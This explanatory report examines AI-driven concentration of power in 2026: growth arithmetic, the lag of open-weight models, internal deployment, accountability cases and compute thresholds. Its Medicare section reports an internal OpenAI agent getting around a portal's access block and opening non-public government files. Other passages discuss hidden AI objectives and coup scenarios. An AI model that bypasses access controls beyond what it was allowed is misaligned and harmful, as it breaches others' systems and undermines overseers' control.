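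This disagreement affects which remedies make sense. Dividing AI among many competing companies would make it harder for one group to rule, but it would also strengthen the competition that pushes people out of decisions. The disagreement also affects accountability. Citizens know whom to question if a few executives rule, even if no court or parliament can remove them, but removing any one person may change very little if the decisions come from competition among AI systems.

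Each account could be right about a different period. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI systems acting alone. In that first period, the winners would be the people with the best AI and the authority to use it. They could concentrate power in their own hands and later find that they could not control the systems they relied on.

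### How faster growth could widen a lead

80,000 Hours also describes how a country or company could gain power by "outgrowing the world". With a monopoly on the best AI, it might grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything. Today no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a leader could pull ahead even if its rivals followed exactly the same path a little later. This happens if growth is faster than exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. A simple curve with this property is:

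output = 1 ÷ (years left before the curve's limit)

When the rival has ten years left, an actor one year ahead has nine. The rival's output is 1/10 and the leader's is 1/9, or 1.1 times as much. When the rival has two years left, its output is 1/2 and the leader's is 1, or twice as much. The table also shows a lead of four months.

| Rival's years left | Rival's growth rate at that moment | Leader's advantage, one year ahead | Leader's advantage, four months ahead |
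|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% a year | 1.11 times | 1.03 times |
| 5 | 20% a year | 1.25 times | 1.07 times |
| 2 | 50% a year | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.5 | 67% a year | 3 times | 1.29 times |
| 1.1 | 91% a year | 11 times | 1.43 times |

Under exponential growth, a leader that stays a fixed time ahead of its rival keeps the same proportional advantage. If both economies grow by 3% a year and the leader is one year ahead, it always has 1.03 times its rival's output, because the rival will grow by that factor in the year it takes to reach the leader's current level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a curve on which the growth rate itself rises, and the leader's advantage goes from about 20 times to about 150 times in one unit of time. The units are arbitrary, so the example illustrates the argument and is not a forecast.

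Exponential growth preserves the balance only if everyone grows at the same rate. If the American economy had grown by 1.5% a year since 1950 instead of about 3%, it would have been roughly the size of Germany's by 2020.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies only if several assumptions hold. One is that growth keeps accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI does a large share of the research, total effort would therefore grow much faster. This is a reason to expect one large acceleration, but the curve in the table requires acceleration without end. If AI's cognitive work grew tenfold each year, for example, a one-year lead in total cognitive work would widen from about 1.05 times to 10 times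 as AI took over from people, and then stop widening.

A tenfold lead in thinking would still be enormous, but thinking is only one input to production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself predicts slower progress in fields that need long or expensive experiments. The curve in the table also reaches infinite output after a finite number of years, so no real economy could follow it to the end.

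The calculation also assumes that the leader and its rival follow the same growth path, which fits two large countries better than a company and the rest of the world. A company with 1% of the world's output would have to grow about a hundredfold relative to everyone else just to match them. Even if it doubled its output relative to theirs every year, this would take between six and seven years, during which governments could tax it, regulate it or break it up. A country with a quarter of the world's output would need only a threefold gain. 80,000 Hours concedes that many complications make outgrowing the world less likely, and thinks it would take a well-coordinated effort.

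Finally, the leader has to stay the same amount of time ahead. If rivals can copy its methods, buy its products or hire its staff, a one-year lead may shrink to a few months just as growth speeds up. In the last row of the table, that would reduce the leader's advantage from 11 times a rival's output to less than one and a half times.

### How quickly others catch up

One measure of how fast AI spreads is the lag between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. It had put the lag at three months in October 2025, so there is no sign that the lag is shrinking.

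The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a range of four to seven months for hacking from the UK's AI Security Institute.

These figures are good evidence against a lasting monopoly on AI of a given quality. They are weaker evidence about the concentration of power, because developers can keep better models for internal use and anyone who downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Even a four-month lead could be decisive if AI research sped up as much as Forethought thinks possible.

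Prices have fallen quickly too. In January 2025, Epoch AI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. In August 2025, it found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A developer that can charge high prices for only a few months will struggle to outgrow the rest of the world economy. Cheaper AI also gives every employer a stronger reason to replace staff. Falling prices therefore count against the 80,000 Hours scenario, in which a few companies collect most of the income, and in favour of the one that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

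Wide access to AI models also has dangers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Results like this strengthen the case for restricting access to the strongest models, even though exclusive access is one of the risk factors for a coup.

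Firms can have access to AI without reorganising their work around it. This is the central point of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before they gained much from it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people will keep control of AI, and that more and more work will consist of directing and supervising it.

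Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that adopt AI slowly to lose out to competitors. Whether they are right depends on how much a firm loses by waiting, which probably varies a great deal. A software company can change its methods in weeks, but a hospital has to satisfy regulators and insurers. Slow adoption would give institutions time to adjust, though it would not by itself keep people's influence from declining over several decades.

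Surveys that count the firms using AI cannot show whether people are losing influence, because a firm may count as a user if a few employees ask a chatbot for help. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision.

### Whether people could still correct it

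In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues model only the feedback that worsens the risks, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could set off strikes, political movements or major conflict before the technology arrives.

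This criticism of the scenario is fair but slightly overstated, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that pressure in one area would undermine resistance in another. A strike works only while employers still need workers, so people who resist early have far more leverage than people who wait until AI can do their jobs. Jedlička's argument is therefore strongest for the early years of automation.

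*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People probably will for some time, but Kulveit and colleagues never claim that elections will disappear. They expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. Voters could still remove those politicians, but the next ones might rely on the same systems.

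A loss of influence is much worse if nobody can reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, dated October 2026, says that anyone predicting a permanent loss has to show that people will hand important decisions to AI, then lose the practical ability to challenge those decisions, and finally lose every realistic way of regaining it. Each step needs its own evidence. Proof that one company earns most of a country's income would support the first step and perhaps part of the second. Even a long period without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

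By this standard, the Apex scenario is better than most, because it explains why correction fails. The president backs down because his economic advice comes from systems that favour Apex, and assistants with the same bias reassure the public. But this explanation works only if less advanced models cannot detect the bias, as 80,000 Hours assumes. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind the most advanced ones, the president's staff could consult one that neither company controls.

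80,000 Hours gives further reasons why concentrated power might last. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting. Human dictators die, but AI systems could preserve a dictator's aims indefinitely. A single power that ruled the world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. These reasons are persuasive for a world that has already automated almost everything, but much less so for the years before that, when governments still need taxpayers and employers still need staff.

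## Who could check the leading AI developers in 2026

In 2026, the institutions that advanced AI might one day weaken were still working. An American court ruled that the president had unlawfully punished an AI company, and an Australian parliamentary committee questioned another company about a break-in by one of its systems. Calling the leading developers "unaccountable" is therefore too simple. But few of the forums that dealt with AI companies that year could do all that accountability requires in Bovens's sense: find out what a company had done, question it and bring about consequences.

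### Systems that stay inside the company

Outsiders may not know which systems a company is using. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to deploy their most capable systems internally first and never release some of them. A company that uses such a system to automate its own research may prefer not to sell it, to keep its lead.

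An internal system can have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. Stix and colleagues worry that a system secretly pursuing its own goals could help build its successors, or that the company could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing. The second outcome resembles the exclusive access in Forethought's coup scenarios, but it doesn't require anyone to be plotting at the start.

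Other dangerous industries face rules before they sell anything. Both makers of new pesticides and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, for example, have to assess risks early and share safety information with the authorities. Stix and colleagues also read more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union. In most, "deploy" could cover use inside a company, and some definitions explicitly include it. Regulators may therefore need fewer new laws than it seems, although the broader reading of "deploy" is not much use until a court accepts it.

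*AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) is mostly about the future. It acknowledges that very little was public about how companies used their internal systems, and that there was no public evidence on whether they used them with less scrutiny. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials at several American agencies on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it. Those officials knew early because Anthropic chose to tell them. The Australian government, however, found out about one of OpenAI's internal systems almost three months after the system had broken into a government website.

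### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. This one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

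Disclosure was much slower than the seriousness of the breach warranted. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament at a senator's request. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | Apparently nobody |
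| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody new, since the email goes unnoticed |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived | The agency's security team |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | More agency executives and the Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency |
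| 17 September | The agency's head of information security briefs the responsible minister's advisers | The minister's office |
| 19 September | The minister's team informs other offices | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Albanese announces the breach | The public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | |
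| 23 November | The government tables its emails and text messages | |

The public learned of the breach after three delays, each with a different cause. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and at least another 29 to report it. The government then took 14 days to tell the public.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It noticed the breach only because of this review. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the second delay occurred because OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to anyone affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports him saying that OpenAI emailed a generic inbox because staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for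 technical people to tell. Both explanations are plausible, but for at least four weeks OpenAI alone decided whether to tell a government that one of the government's websites had been broken into.

Part of the last delay was bureaucratic. Services Australia rated the impact as low, and nobody had told the AI Safety Institute until a minister's aide asked about it on 19 September, warning that "we will get asked when they were advised". But the agency also wanted some control over the news. Information Age reports that on 18 September the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. The government may have had good reasons to investigate quietly first, but OpenAI may also have had good reasons for its own delay, which Albanese criticised when he announced the breach six days later.

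The official account also changed. In September, Marles said the agent's visits to three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal". Information Age later reported that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, some of it non-public.

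Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. The evidence was in OpenAI's own records. The company said it was using about 7,000 specialised chips to review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. An outside investigator would have needed OpenAI's permission to see the data and a great deal of money to search it. Counting the company's chips would not have revealed the breach, because one agent's research task would be hard to notice among billions of runs.

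Kwon apologised to the committee and said that the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". The chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. At the time of the hearing, the government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting mandatory, a requirement OpenAI said it would welcome.

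OpenAI's conduct had already improved. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitored models as they worked during training, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, down from 83 days. But no Australian law required this, so OpenAI could return to its old practice if reporting became costly or embarrassing.

### A dispute over military use

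In the Australian case, a company acted without a government's knowledge. A dispute in the United States that same year was over who sets the limits when the government is the customer.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

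In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that the best AI was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it from using AI to combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

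Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement. So the two sides said they agreed about much of what the military should not do, but disagreed about whether a supplier could forbid it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

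There is a good case for the department's position. Voters can remove a president, but not the head of Anthropic. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That is a lot to ask of a commander during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change.

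On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, even though the second treated it as essential. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Some agencies began cutting off access the same day.

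The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts, and it got opposite results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum. Hegseth notified Congress, as the law required, but his letters did not describe what milder measures the department had considered. The day after the designation was signed, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that the ruling permanently blocked this designation.

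On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The judges did not dispute the California court's conclusions and saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but they read the law before them as depending on what a supplier does, whatever its motives. The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

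On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company says the judges overlooked evidence of retaliation, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

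The two courts seem to contradict each other about how much control Anthropic had because they considered different moments. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered what happens after delivery. Once the department has a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what officials ask it. The appeals court considered training, when a developer decides what a model will refuse to do. In the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, the team that could only exchange messages with a model failed to find its hidden objective, so an army has reason to be careful with any supplier's AI. But the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Hidden behaviour is therefore a weak reason to single out Anthropic.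 The appeals court relied on a better one, the company's openly declared restrictions.

Forethought had hoped that contract terms would restrain governments. Here the government threatened to override the terms, punished Anthropic, which had insisted on them, and turned to its competitors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Competition makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also made it easier for the government to find a willing supplier.

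Even if the department had accepted the two limits, Anthropic could not have checked whether officials kept to them. The limits were purely contractual, so somebody inside the department would have had to report a breach. Technical enforcement would have solved this problem, but it would also have let a private company switch off part of an army's equipment during a war. The case therefore raises concerns about both an AI company having too much power over the state and a state having no limits on its AI.

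A law banning the two uses would bind the department whichever supplier it chose, and elected representatives would have decided on it. The courts could not provide such a law, because the question before them was whether the government had lawfully excluded Anthropic, not whether the military should use AI for surveillance. In an earlier order in the California case, Judge Lin (2026) made clear that the department did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers.

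### What each check can compel

Most of the other checks on developers in 2026 also depended on someone's consent. The table compares what each check can require. It omits Australia's parliamentary inquiry because the inquiry has no powers outside Australia.

| Check | What it can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety policy | Staff have to follow it | The company can rewrite it |
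| Outside evaluators working inside the company | Nothing beyond what the company has agreed to | The company grants the access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nothing, since it is voluntary | No court can enforce it |
| Illinois audit law | An audit of the developer | An audit is only as good as the auditor's access |
| California's law on frontier AI | Published safety plans, reports of critical incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Narrow definition of an incident and small fines |
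| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect only in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | Documents, access for evaluation, changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market, and large fines | Unclear reach over purely internal systems |

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which shows how easily a company can change its own policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Outsiders would most want the pledge to hold when companies are competing, though continuing may be sensible for a developer that expects a less careful rival to take its place if it pauses.

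In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. This is the most direct answer to the problem of internal deployment, because the evaluators could examine systems that no other outsider sees. They could also help in a case like the Medicare breach if they had access to the records of training runs and were free to warn the people affected. Under an earlier, more modest proposal by Stix and colleagues, each company would set up its own board to oversee internal use and would share safety information with selected government agencies.

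The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Anthropic signed the accord a month after a federal court found that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Companies may be reluctant to show their weaknesses to an overseer chosen by a president who has used federal purchasing to punish one of them.

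The state laws have more force, but they might not have changed much in the Australian case. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but that term mainly covers events that involve death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Opening some health statistics would probably not count. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most two days of what OpenAI said it was spending on its review. For companies of this size, the duty to publish a plan and be seen to follow it probably matters more than the fine.

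The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body in the table. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order the company to withdraw the model from the European market. Those powers are clearest for models that a company sells in Europe. The AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, the stage at which OpenAI's agent opened the Medicare files. It also exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could not use it to settle a European dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

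## Counting chips and computation

Most checks on AI developers in 2026 depended on what the developers chose to reveal. Counting hardware depends less on their disclosures, because chipmakers, cloud providers and planning offices also keep records of who has computing capacity. The case for using those records rests on four properties of compute that Sastry and colleagues identified: it is detectable, excludable (a supplier can withhold it) and quantifiable, and few firms can produce it.

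Power use gives a sense of how detectable AI hardware is. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, the most widely used AI chips of 2023 and 2024, draws 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s therefore draws more than 25 megawatts, before counting cooling and networking. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide could draw more than 100 megawatts. An owner could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, though probably at much greater cost. Most large data centres also do ordinary computing, so finding one doesn't prove that it runs AI.

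Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Code is much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. An inspector can also count chips and look up how fast each type works, but cannot look up the talent of a research team.

### Who makes the chips and who has them

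Several steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on a few companies. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* describes the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips need. TSMC makes most of those chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and TSMC joins the memory to the processor.

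Fast memory may be the best component to count. The four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, since phones and personal computers also use these wafers. But the four designers used nearly all the fast memory in the second half of 2025. A regulator tracking this memory would need figures from three companies and would have few ordinary electronics to filter out.

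Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at more than two-thirds, but these figures suggest that is too high, since the 71% includes Meta's share, which is roughly a tenth of the world total.

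Chip use is distributed differently from chip ownership because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses as a reference figure for chips in operation. Much of the remainder probably runs smaller developers' models, image generators and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

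Counts like these can be used to test forecasts. Forethought's estimate of 1 to 10 billion AI workers by 2030 implies a project with about 10²³ FLOP per second. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision ordinarily used for AI, so OpenAI had a capacity of about 1.7 × 10²¹ at the end of 2025. It would need 57 times as much for such a project. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that rate it would reach the required level in just under three years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long without an economic transformation, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

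### What a regulator would collect

Researchers have produced these estimates without any legal powers. A regulator could require the underlying records, each of which shows something different.

| Record | Who holds it | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and transfers | Chipmakers, sellers and resellers | Who bought which chips | Smuggling, and who rents the chips later |
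| Data-centre sites | Planning offices, power companies and satellite operators | Where large capacity is, and roughly how much | Who uses it, and for what |
| Cloud customers | Cloud providers | Who rents capacity, and how much | The purpose of the work |
| Large training runs | AI developers | Who is building a very large model | Small models, and what anyone does with a finished one |

Sales records are currently the weakest of these for outsiders, because chipmakers do not consistently publish exact figures. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most estimates is about twice the lower end. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international register where makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an AI chip. Each chip might carry a unique identifier, though nobody had settled on a cheap way to add one.

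A register that started late could still catch up. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, a register that recorded only new chips would cover the following share of all the capacity ever sold:

share covered = 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5^(years since the register began)

This gives 60% after one year and 84% after two. The register could therefore ignore older chips and still show who held most of the world's capacity.

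A world total would be much less reliable for finding a hidden project. Epoch AI cites a very uncertain estimate that smugglers took over 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. That would be at most about 0.6% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, too little to notice in the total. But if all of those chips were H100s and one owner ran them together at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, enough to reach the American thresholds.

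AI data centres are getting easier to find. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of global AI compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports and satellite images, then uses permits and company statements to estimate each one's power and computing capacity. The method also works to some extent in China, where Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images, alongside other methods, as an independent check on permits and company publications.

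Cloud providers can also identify the users. They already bill customers by the chip-hour, and those records can rule out some projects. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 would need almost 7 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a customer who had rented 100,000 chip-hours could not have trained a model of that size with that provider's chips alone. But the customer might have rented more elsewhere, so a regulator would have to combine reports from several providers. Those reports would also attract spies, since they would show how much each company was investing in its next model.

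### How export rules define an AI chip

A count needs a rule for which chips to include. Sastry and colleagues would limit it mainly to high-end data-centre chips. The best-known legal definition comes from American export controls, which since October 2023 have rated a chip by its "total processing performance":

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

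Bits are the binary digits that store a number. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits makes ratings comparable. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a rating of roughly 15,800. The controls apply to any chip rated 4,800 or above, and to some slower chips that have high performance for their area.

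Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit US export rules. The first rules, from 2022, covered a chip only if it could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. The United States then dropped the connection speed condition. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a rating of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 threshold of a further rule.

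The H20 also shows why a register should record the type of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 325,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024, with the combined computing power of only 49,000 H100s. Even this conversion can mislead, because the H20 has more memory than an H100 and moves data to and from memory faster, which often matters more than arithmetic when a model is writing an answer. Brain-inspired chips are harder still to compare, because operations per second may describe them poorly.

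### Thresholds and how to calculate them

A compute threshold imposes legal duties on a developer whose model took more than a set amount of computation to train. The EU AI Act sets this threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

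The American executive order of 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological data, since a small specialised model might also be dangerous. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also sets the threshold at 10²⁶. It counts computation from later rounds of training as well as the first, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's forthcoming RAISE Act uses the same computation threshold.

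For the language models behind chatbots, a rule of thumb gives the approximate amount:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights. For each token of text, the model multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight, which takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below the EU line of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same model would slightly exceed if trained on 24 trillion tokens.

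| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | None |
| The example above | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | EU |
| An invented larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | EU and American |

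DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Someone who put all 671 billion into the formula would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model had passed the EU line. Outsiders often cannot do the calculation, because developers of closed models seldom publish both numbers. A regulator could require developers to disclose them, or estimate the computation from the number of chips and how long they ran.

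### When less computation does the same work

A threshold measures the computation used to train a model, but better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train could be matched three years later with 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is close to what GPT-3 needed in 2020 and far below every general threshold.

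Estimates of the real rate vary. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This is a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the gain on the order of 400% a year (fivefold, if taken literally) but does not derive the figure.

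| Efficiency gain each year | FLOP needed after three years for what once took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 5-fold | 8 × 10²² |

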